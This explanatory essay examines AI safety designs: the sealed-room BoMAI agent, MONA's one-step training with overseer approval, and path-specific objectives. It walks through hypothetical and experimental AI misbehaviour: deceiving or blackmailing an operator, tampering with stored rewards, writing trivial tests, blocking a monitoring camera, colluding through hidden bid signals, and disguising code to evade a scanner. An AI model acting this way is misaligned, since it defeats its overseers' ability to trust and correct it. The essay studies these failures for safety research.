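BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the computer first ends the episode by recording a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

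Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the operator is a cancer researcher who wants a research proposal. She gives a reward of 0.8 at each of the first six steps and then leaves, so the episode's total is 4.8. She may spend the next two years testing the proposal, but the total stays at 4.8 whatever she finds.

The zeros are essential because if the episode merely paused while she was out, BoMAI could gain by sending her on an errand that led her to give higher rewards at the last four steps.

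Keeping information in is an engineering problem, and an appendix to the 2019 paper sketches a solution. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage around the outside to block electromagnetic signals. She types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole setup. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether she could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build the setup.

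The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. Cohen and colleagues don't count her presence as a safety measure, and for simple tasks an automatic grader could replace her.

### Two episodes in one diagram

BoMAI's text in the first episode has these effects:

text in episode 1 → operator → rewards in episode 1

text in episode 1 → operator → outside world after the door opens → operator in episode 2 → rewards in episode 2

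BoMAI chooses its text only to increase the current episode's total reward, which is at the end of the upper chain. The lower chain may include large and lasting effects, since a good proposal could change how doctors treat cancer, but no arrow leads from those effects back to the rewards of episode 1. BoMAI therefore has no incentive to control the outside world, and any change it causes there is a side effect, like the heat from the warehouse lamp.

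In terms of the horizon rule for learning opponents, H is zero and r can take any value. The walls are still necessary because, without them, BoMAI could affect the outside world in ways that reached back into the room before the episode ended.

| Part of the world | Can BoMAI's text affect it? | Can it then affect this episode's reward? | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
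| Operator's decision to leave early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside world while the door is shut | No | No | No |
| Outside world after the door opens | Yes | No | No |
| Rewards in later episodes | Yes | No | No |

The third row depends on the room having no leaks. If BoMAI could get a message out at step 3, and someone outside could then pressure the operator at step 5, there would be a path through the outside world, and BoMAI would have a reason to use it. *How BoMAI Might fail*, a commentary on the 2019 design, doubts that the proposed box would be free of leaks. Ordinary software sandboxes offer much less protection, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

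### Incentives inside the room

BoMAI's reward depends on what the operator thinks of its work, so it has an incentive to control her beliefs. Suppose she would give a reward of 0.6 per step for a proposal that would work but is hard to follow, and 0.9 for an elegant one with a flaw she would miss. BoMAI will offer the flawed proposal. Her experiments would expose the flaw, but only after the episode has ended.

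BoMAI also has an incentive to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai gave an example in the comments on Michael Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which introduced an early draft of the paper. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. She does. If BoMAI tells her so at the first of ten steps, she might give it a reward of 1 and leave, for a total of 1. If it falsely reassures her and she gives it 0.7 at every step, it gets 7. At the last step, it would have no future reward to lose by telling her the truth. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving the room.

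BoMAI might also try blackmail, by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than deception but not extremely dangerous. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, so she could defeat the threat by doing nothing once she leaves. That would be hard, because she has to go home and, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, an operator could carry out BoMAI's plans without knowing it.

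They think people can safely fix ordinary deception by trial and error, because a bad proposal is not a catastrophe. After one proposal fails, a better-informed team could ask for another, then ask in a separate episode for the best argument against it. Dai objected that BoMAI would also choose the counterargument for how convincing it sounds. The team would then need an argument against the counterargument, and so on through a rapidly growing tree of episodes.

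Alternatively, two agents in the room could debate a yes-or-no question, with one winning if the operator decides "yes" and the other if she decides "no". Both lose if the door opens early. Without the sealed room, either debater would have an incentive to gain enough power to settle the debate in its own favour. The sealed debaters each have a reason to expose the other's false claims, but this helps only if exposing a deception is easier than carrying one out. In the discussion of the draft, neither Dai nor Cohen had a way to verify that it is.

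The 2021 paper adds a version of BoMAI that earns its score by improving the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, she reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability she gives it. The agent uses a log of past events to estimate how likely the event is, and scores her probability with the logarithmic rule. If the agent believes the event has a 0.8 chance and she enters 0.5, its expected score is −0.69. If it can teach her enough to enter 0.8, the score rises to −0.50.

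The event may happen long after the episode, so this version can work on questions that take a long time to resolve. The agent has no reason to bring the event about, because it predicts the log as though its own actions couldn't affect it. The agent would still need to be in the sealed room. Cohen and colleagues note that it would otherwise have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with someone better at predicting.

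### Ideas that leave with the operator

BoMAI's incentive to influence the operator ends with the episode, but its influence may last longer. Dai worried that BoMAI would talk the operator into a view of the world in which it deserved the maximum reward, and that she would then want to spread this view. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that BoMAI's best strategy would be hypnosis or something similar if the episodes and answers were long enough. *How BoMAI Might fail* describes a hypothetical case in which BoMAI makes a very convincing argument that people should do whatever AIs want. The argument would earn a high reward in the room and could go viral once the operator left.

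Cohen replied that BoMAI would not be trying to make the idea spread, and that an idea is unlikely to cause a catastrophe outside the room by accident. He suggested that a second operator, who could only end the episode, watch the first for signs of hypnosis. If someone still came out hypnotized, he said, people could change the setup and try again. Dai thought this could make matters worse, because each change would block one kind of manipulation and leave BoMAI to find another, which might be catastrophic.

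An idea chosen to please one person for an hour is probably much less dangerous than one designed to spread. But the two goals overlap, since an idea that persuades a sceptical expert may also persuade the people she talks to. The diagram shows only that BoMAI has no reason to seek ideas that spread, not how large this overlap is.

### When the agent has a different diagram

BoMAI isn't given the designers' diagram we have used so far, so it has to learn how its rewards arise. It considers a huge set of world-models, each predicting the observations and rewards that will follow BoMAI's actions. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model given its experience and plans with it. This model may include an incentive that the real situation lacks.

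Cohen and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. The rewards are final when the door opens, but they are stored in a computer's memory, which something could later alter. BoMAI could therefore hold either of two beliefs about its reward:

text → operator → reward she enters

text → operator → outside world → reward the memory later holds

If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, these two models have made the same predictions about every reward so far, and more ordinary episodes would not favour one over the other. But they can lead BoMAI to act differently. Suppose an honest effort earns 8 points. BoMAI could instead spend part of the episode tricking the operator into starting a process after she leaves. She would enter only 6 points, but the process would have an 80% chance of changing the stored total to 10. BoMAI makes the honest effort if it uses the entered-reward model,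 which predicts 6 points for the trick, but it tricks her if it uses the stored-reward model, which predicts an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2.

BoMAI is myopic under both models because it optimizes only the reward for the current episode. In the second model, however, that reward isn't settled until after the episode, so a short horizon no longer prevents BoMAI's actions from affecting its reward through the outside world. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave "nicely".

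If BoMAI tried the trick and the reward didn't change, it would have evidence against the stored-reward model. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the discussion of the draft that BoMAI could therefore act on such a mistake only a finite number of times. But by the time BoMAI learned from a mistake, the operator would already have started the process, and any harm would already be done. Cohen wanted BoMAI to reject the false model without having to test it.

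### A prior that freezes the outside world

Since the data can't distinguish the two models, Cohen and colleagues rely on the prior, the probability BoMAI assigns to each model before it has any experience. They give a model a lower prior the more memory it needs during an episode.

Each model is a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine has to predict the rewards using only a limited tape. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape, but it can't output any rewards. A model of the entered reward can wait until the episode ends to work out what happened in the outside world, but a model of the stored reward has to work out what will happen there before it can output the reward, so that calculation has to fit on the limited tape.

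The prior weight of a model ν is proportional to

$$\beta^{\mathrm{Space}(\nu)}$$

multiplied by a factor that depends on the machine. β is a number between 0 and 1. Space is the number of cells on the limited tape, plus, in the 2021 version, an allowance for memory built into the machine itself. Suppose the entered-reward model needs 1,000 cells and the stored-reward model needs 1,010. Leaving aside the other factor, β = 0.5 makes the first model 1,024 times as probable as the second. With β = 0.1, it is ten billion times as probable. The ratio stays the same for as long as the two models make the same predictions.

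Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions. The entered reward is such a feature. Their safety result rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, which holds that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more space than the true model. If $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model BoMAI uses in episode i, they prove that

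$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\ \text{is benign}\big]=1$$

A severe enough penalty on memory brings the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards as close to 1 as desired.

The proof relies on BoMAI's model eventually becoming accurate about the consequences of what BoMAI actually does. With a small enough β, the model will also very probably end up needing no more space than the true one. By the assumption, an accurate model that wasn't benign would need more space than the true one, so a model that meets both conditions must be benign.

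The assumption is plausible, because simulating a room and the world outside should take more memory than simulating the room alone, but the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared the size of simulated control tasks with the width of the smallest neural network that had done well on each. The widths generally rose with the size of the task, from 8 units for a pendulum described by 3 numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But another walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed only 400. These networks also controlled the simulated systems and didn't have to model them as BoMAI would. The researchers present the comparison as preliminary and suggest testing pairs of environments in which one fully contains the other.

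### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't establish when the safe period begins. *How BoMAI Might fail* describes a hypothetical case in which BoMAI tries to take over the world after an episode and a magic angel stops it. BoMAI gains nothing from the attempt and eventually gives up such plans, so the angel has only a finite amount of work to do. Without the angel, the first attempt might succeed.

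Cohen and colleagues answer informally that long before BoMAI understood the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there, it would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens. A human mentor could demonstrate this by choosing BoMAI's actions for whole episodes. The argument seems a good reason to expect BoMAI to lose interest in what happens after the door opens, but it doesn't rule out the stored-reward model, which also predicts a row of zeros after an early exit unless somebody changes them later.

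The mentor also explores on BoMAI's behalf. Cohen explained in the discussion that an agent exploring out of curiosity might try killing everyone to check whether that was a strange way to get reward. BoMAI asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that it relies on her less and less, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as she would. However, their upper limit on this reliance is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true model. A severe memory penalty makes that weight tiny if the true model needs a lot of space, so the penalty that makes BoMAI safer in the long run may also make it rely on the mentor for longer.

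The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. If somebody changed the stored rewards, BoMAI would learn from the altered record, which would fit the stored-reward model better. The safety result therefore depends on the security of the same memory that this model would give BoMAI an incentive to tamper with.

Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope a practical system could borrow parts of the design, but its builders would have to check whether the safety argument still held for their approximation.

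### What the room costs

An agent in the room can't search the web, run a laboratory or talk to customers. Cohen suggested that an automatic system could make proteins from BoMAI's text, measure them and give a reward, but the equipment would have to be inside the sealed space. Slow feedback is a bigger problem. The cancer researcher might want to replace the 4.8 with a more accurate score once her experiments finish. That would teach BoMAI to write proposals that work, but it would also make the reward depend on events outside the room and give BoMAI an incentive to influence the experiments.

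Christiano thought these limits would put BoMAI's users at a disadvantage. They would get answers that looked good to a person, while people using less restricted AI advisers would soon outcompete them.

The design also allows large changes over many episodes. After a hundred visits, a laboratory's whole programme might follow BoMAI's proposals, and its staff might trust BoMAI enough to reward it generously. BoMAI has no incentive to cause this in any one episode. But if the laboratory ran several versions and kept the one with the highest reward over a year, this training loop would favour versions that made later operators more generous, much as selection favoured recommenders that changed their users.

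### Short episodes and trained models

BoMAI's short horizon is written into its planning rule. Developers of current models can choose which rewards count in training, but the model may learn a different goal. In an exchange in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant worries that training meant to produce only short-term desires may also produce long-term ones. The other agrees that this might happen but doesn't think it dooms the approach.

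The 2026 post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers whether a model that has come to want reward for its own sake would want it only in the current episode or for every copy of itself. The post tentatively gives the first a 55% chance in the near future and the second 45%. One reason to expect the second is that the text models learn from tends to treat all copies of a model as a single AI with one name. As weak evidence for the second, the post describes a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its graders. When they asked it to write instructions for a program that detects such behaviour, it wrote faulty ones, although nobody would use the program in that episode.

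A model that expects someone to change its rewards later could also have a reason to affect the world after an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) raises the speculative possibility that some AIs will help future AIs take over because they expect to be rewarded for it afterwards. This resembles BoMAI's stored-reward model, except these AIs also care about what happens later.

Keeping episodes apart can even make a long-term aim harder to remove. Suppose developers train a model to confess in one episode to any cheating it did in another. A model that wants reward across episodes may hide a cheat so that it can use it again. It then scores badly on the confession, and training pushes against the long-term aim. If no episode can affect another, the model never has a reason to give up reward now for reward later, so training doesn't penalize the aim. The aim may then affect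 the model's behavior only after release, when its episodes do affect one another.

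## Rewarding one step at a time

BoMAI still plans ahead within an episode, which is why it falsely reassured the operator in Dai's example. An agent that maximized only the reward for its current reply would have told her the truth, because that earned a reward of 1 at that step, compared with 0.7 for the false reassurance.

However, a lot of useful work also requires giving up reward now to get more later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way for an agent to do such work without being trained to plan for later rewards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to optimize only one step ahead. An overseer provides the foresight by judging each action, as in the apple-collecting experiments of Uesato and colleagues.

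The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high total score and includes at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so in a conversation a step might be one reply.

### Replacing later rewards with approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes

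$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where r is the reward for a step, T is the last step and γ discounts later rewards. MONA removes the sum and maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

Suppose an agent that has to write a report can start by writing the first page or by collecting data. Writing the first page earns 0.2 immediately, and the overseer expects it to add 0.1 later. Collecting data earns nothing immediately, but the overseer expects it to add 0.5 later. MONA therefore gives collecting data the higher reward, 0.5 compared with 0.3. If the data would also let the agent deceive a grader at step 6, MONA would not use the reward from that deception to train the first step.

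In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call these two sources of foresight "foresight-via-reward" and "foresight-via-optimization". The first comes from a person who sets rewards by judging what will be useful. The second comes from the training method, which credits earlier actions for later rewards whether or not anyone understands why the actions led to those rewards.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper applies the path test to a single action. In the diagram for ordinary training, every later reward counts toward the score:

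action → resulting state → later states → later rewards

In MONA's diagram, only two things count when the agent learns from this action:

action → resulting state → immediate reward and approval

The action still affects later states and the rewards they produce, but those rewards don't count toward the action's score. A MONA agent can therefore have a control incentive on the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent can also have control incentives on later states and rewards.

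An agent trained with MONA could work for a thousand steps in a single episode and affect the world permanently, as long as training scores each action separately. For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues did this by cutting every recorded run into one-step episodes and then using a standard training method.

### Tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on 649 short Python problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

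The agent first wrote ten tests. A frozen copy of the model rated whether each test had a valid input and the correct expected output, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

Suppose careful tests and trivial tests both get a rating of 0.9, and the agent's code passes 60% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total reward is 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 with careful tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 with trivial tests, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA excludes the reward for the code from the first step, so the agent gets 0.09 for either set.

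Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with identical feedback, so the methods differed only in whether the reward for the code could affect how the agent learned to write tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem that required capitalizing the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

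By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Proper sorting code would also have passed, but it was eight characters longer, which would have reduced the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the agent's code returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on the held-out tests.

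Both agents tried multi-step exploits during training, but only ordinary training reinforced these exploits. But MONA gave the agent no incentive to write varied tests, since ten copies of a correct trivial test would also have satisfied the rater. The agent probably kept writing varied tests because it already did so before training. MONA removed the reward for changing that behavior, and a model that started out writing trivial tests might have continued to do so.

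### Blocking the camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. Episodes last at most 50 moves, so the extra moves for blocking the camera can't lose the agent more than 0.5 points, which is less than the 1 point it earns for the second box. Farquhar and colleagues created the approval by calculating the best policy for an agent whose goal is exactly one box in the hole, then using that policy's expected score from each state onwards.

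*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the team's released data to confirm the final rates. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so this is not an independent replication.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had worked only because the agent never discovered the exploit. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

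They also varied how many moves ahead the agent was trained to optimise for, from one to the whole episode, and how much random noise they added to the approval. With accurate approval, a horizon of one move was enough to produce the intended behaviour. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at long horizons it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon let the agent perform well without blocking the camera.

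With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it exploited the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval did, so bad approval can be worse than none. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned the exploit. The designer of a real task wouldn't know how many steps the easiest exploit takes, so they would have to guess at a safe horizon and err toward a short one.

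A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher score, either. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it pursues a reward that leads to a large loss.

A further experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes hiding their price limits in the size of their bids, and earned more when they did. They therefore had an incentive to collude, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training setup for the agents' failure to keep colluding.

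### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could give more accurate approval by waiting to see how an action turns out. However, this would restore the path that MONA removes:

action → later states → observed result → approval

Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder version in another two-step task, where a language model wrote a summary and then made a decision based on it. To rate the summary, they had a frozen model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later step, but it learned to slant the tone of its summaries to convey information to the frozen model that they were meant to leave out. The same could happen with the programming tests. If a frozen model wrote the code, and the approval were the share of tests it passed, trivial tests would again earn the most.

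The paper ranks ways of forming approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer forms approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task after this action | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Can misjudge an action that looks good |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high score because it foresees an exploit |
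| Finishes the task and uses the result | The agent may steer them into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Exploits that work in the simulation return |
| Lets the agent finish for real and uses the reward | Same incentives as ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right one.

Both experiments took the approval as given, but in most real tasks it would have to come from an overseer who doesn't already know the ideal policy. Heath tried to learn the approval in Camera Dropbox. One small model estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to the exploit, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of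 the time.

Heath does not count this as a success for safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to exploit the camera. The runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could improve the agent's performance or bring back the exploit. Still, the result shows that the original experiment's perfect score depended heavily on perfect approval.

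### What can still go wrong within a step

MONA does not stop the agent from exploiting its reward in a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, but the penalty for long code outweighed the reward it gained by doing so.

Exploits of this kind also occur in commercial training. The software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to issue a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail a task, because the training system discarded such examples instead of penalizing them. It also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Each trick needs only one action, so a one-step horizon would not have prevented either. Cursor fixed the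 first by counting broken commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

Under the theorem, the agent also still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval. Like BoMAI, a MONA agent would offer a flawed proposal if the overseer rated it above a sound one. But it has no incentive to use its first step to win her trust so that she rates its fifth step higher.

A commenter on the blog post worried that an agent trained this way to use a computer would learn actions that impress its overseer and achieve nothing. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied that the overseer's mistakes need not accumulate. If the overseer of an agent booking a restaurant table wrongly approves a click on the menu, they can approve going back at the next step. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which seemed safe to him. His reply is reasonable for a weak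 agent and a task that people understand, but the overseer has to notice a mistake to correct it at the next step.

To limit the damage, Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps well below the size at which one could do unacceptable harm. But very small steps are hard to judge, so Shah suggested grouping perhaps a hundred clicks into one step. If the agent is very capable, a step large enough to judge may also be dangerous.

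MONA changes what training rewards, but a model may have aims that training didn't reward. A character it acquired earlier might lead it to carry out a multi-step exploit anyway. Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent that reasons about its own situation and takes one action that commits its later selves to a plan. MONA gives it no incentive to do this, but agents that do well in training might be inclined to do it. Developers could also accidentally bring back the longer horizon if they kept whichever trained models achieved the best final results, as in population-based training.

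### Plans the overseer can't foresee

How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on what the overseer can foresee. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after it. At every step, the agent then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. The expert's own choice is always available, so the agent's expected total is at least as high as the expert's, and the agent plays perfectly if the expert does.

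An agent can therefore do better than its overseer but still miss the best plan. Suppose a bold chess move wins 60% of games if the agent plays on, but only 40% if the overseer does, while a quiet move wins 50% either way. Ordinary training can discover the bold move. An overseer who rates each move by how often they would win from there gives the bold move 0.4 and the quiet one 0.5, so MONA teaches the quiet one. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous case from Go, move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. MONA would probably not have found this move, which experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant.

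In chess and Go, nobody would want to give up these moves, because the score measures exactly what the players want. When the score is flawed, a surprising plan may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw. The overseer may be unable to tell which, and using MONA means giving up both kinds of plan.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. Shah wrote in the comments that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. Since then, agents have exploited their graders often enough to supply several benchmarks with examples, and OpenAI's agents have attacked another company's computers during a test. The case for using MONA despite its drawbacks is stronger than it was, although many of the cheats in those benchmarks take only a command or two.

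### Longer training runs

Several recent training methods instead cover many steps. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes training for tool use that must optimize complete runs instead of separate turns. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents on runs with more than 75 rounds of tool use.

Cursor's work shows why this is attractive. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain that Composer can work through hundreds of actions, which is more text than it can read at once. When it runs out of room, it summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. In one case, it worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. Training applies the final reward to everything Composer wrote along the way, including the summaries:

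summary → later work → final result → reward

A summary is good if it helps with the later work, and the final result measures this directly. In the company's evaluations, using that result to train Composer to summarize halved the errors that summarizing caused, compared with a carefully written prompt. A MONA overseer would have to judge each summary by reading it. But the final reward would also reinforce a summary in which Composer noted how to fool the tests.

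Long runs give agents more opportunities for this. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents several hours, describes attempted exploits that took more than 30 or 40 steps but used only 5 to 45% as much text as honest work on the same task. An audit of 20 tasks found at least one attempt on 15 of them, but no exploit earned any reward. If an exploit did succeed in training, a method that rewards the final result would reinforce every step of it. Under MONA, each step would have to look useful to the overseer.

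The usual alternative is to catch exploits and stop rewarding them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes searching the training tasks for loopholes beforehand, then setting the reward of every confirmed exploit to zero during training. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of runs throughout. That is encouraging, but the figure excludes any exploits that the grader missed. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training against a detector can teach an agent to evade the detector. In their example, an agent that earns money by sending malicious emails learns to compress the code so that a scanner doesn't recognise it. MONA gives the agent no reason to do this unless compressing the code looks useful to the overseer.

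Critics mostly doubt that MONA can compete with other training methods. *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* rejects it mainly because it would make agents less capable. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, thinks much current training already resembles MONA, since people often rate a chatbot's replies one at a time. He thinks this limits long-term power-seeking, but expects that developers may give up this protection as they trade safety for capability.

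One commenter argued that seeking power is useful only if the benefits arrive within the period a reward covers, which is currently short. Another expected this period to grow to a year or even ten, because many valuable tasks depend on long memory and are hard to divide. Byrnes added that a capable planner might look further ahead than the period covered in its training, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a career plan for the next thirty years.

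Long tasks don't always need equally long training runs. *Reasoning Cache* describes a way to train a language model on short stretches in which it alternates between reasoning and summarizing. The model keeps improving its answers over reasoning ten times as long as any used in training. This removes one practical reason for long training runs, but a short run can still reward an early step for its effect on a later one. MONA's performance on long, realistic tasks is still unknown. Shah wrote that his team had wanted to try more realistic tasks but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. He said they had since moved on to other projects.

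## Scoring an agent as if it had left a variable alone

MONA gives an action no credit for any later reward, even one that designers would be happy for the agent to plan for. For example, a recommender might keep a reader clicking by ordering posts well or by changing her opinions. Instead of using MONA, its designers could count every click except those it gains by changing her opinions. The recommender would still affect her opinions, but doing so would no longer raise its score.

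### Predicting the original reader's clicks

Everitt and colleagues draw an ordinary recommender's task with two chains:

posts → clicks

posts → reader's opinions → clicks

The longer chain creates a control incentive on the reader's opinions. If it is easier to predict what emotional readers will click, for instance, the recommender may gain by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions. In the redesigned task, a separately trained model predicts whether the reader would click, given the opinions she held at the start, and the recommender earns the predicted clicks:

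posts → predicted clicks

posts → reader's opinions → actual clicks

Her changed opinions still affect the actual clicks, but those clicks no longer count towards the recommender's score. The recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, and therefore to find posts she would like.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example. A recommender offers five links in turn, and the reader leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks a cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks her first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks every panda post after it. The expected numbers of clicks are:

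| Series | Actual clicks | Predicted clicks of the original reader |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The ordinary recommender chooses pandas. The redesigned one chooses cats, because it gets no credit for the fondness that the first panda post creates.

This works only if the prediction is about the original reader. A model trained on records of whole visits would learn that readers always click the second panda post, and would predict 2.00 for the panda series. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the service offered it on its own. Carey and colleagues had suggested showing each reader only one post. The commenter objects that this would leave a real service with far less training data. Services also estimate a reader's opinions by grouping her with similar readers,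 which makes it hard to separate the opinions she arrived with from those she formed while reading.

### Variables that are hard to score and easy to manipulate

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this idea into a general method three years before MONA. The method applies to what the paper calls delicate state, meaning parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that are both subtle and manipulable. A variable is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

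A variable can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with political views, or designers may have a ranking in mind that they can't describe. Sometimes they can write a reward but can't enforce it. For instance, if the variable is the program that computes the reward, an agent that alters the program may also remove the penalty for altering it. The law may forbid certain rewards, such as one for moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

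### Holding the variable at its default

A path-specific objective counts only the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen paths. To calculate it, the designer picks a default action ā and works out what values the delicate variable Z would take after it. The agent's actual action a then gets the score it would have earned if Z had taken those values and everything else had responded to a as usual. In symbols, the score is

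$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines a control incentive. There it helps an analyst detect an incentive, and here it serves as the agent's score.

If the default is to show the reader nothing, and her opinions would then stay as they are, this method gives the same scores as predicting the original reader's clicks. The scores differ when her opinions would have changed anyway. Suppose the local zoo is about to announce a panda's birth, so that by the second link the reader will click every panda post, whatever the recommender has shown her. One cat post followed by four panda posts now scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while five panda posts score 0.4 × 5 = 2. The recommender can respond to her new fondness for pandas but gains nothing by creating it.

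The proof that the incentive disappears uses the path test. S stands for everything else that changes, such as whether the reader is still on the site. At each step, the action and S can both affect the next value of Z, and Z can affect S and the reward. We delete every arrow that runs into a later Z from the current action, any later action, or S. If the arrows from S remained, the post could still affect the reader's opinions through her having read it. With all these arrows deleted, no chain leads from the action to Z, so there is no path through Z to the score and no control incentive on Z, whatever the numerical values are.

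With the arrows removed, Z takes the values it would have had after the default action ā, as the definition of a path-specific effect specifies. The effect of a is then the score with a minus the score with ā. The score with ā is the same for every candidate action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. An agent that maximizes the path-specific objective is therefore also optimal in the reduced diagram. This diagram shows the agent's incentives, even though the effects that the removed arrows represent still exist in the real world.

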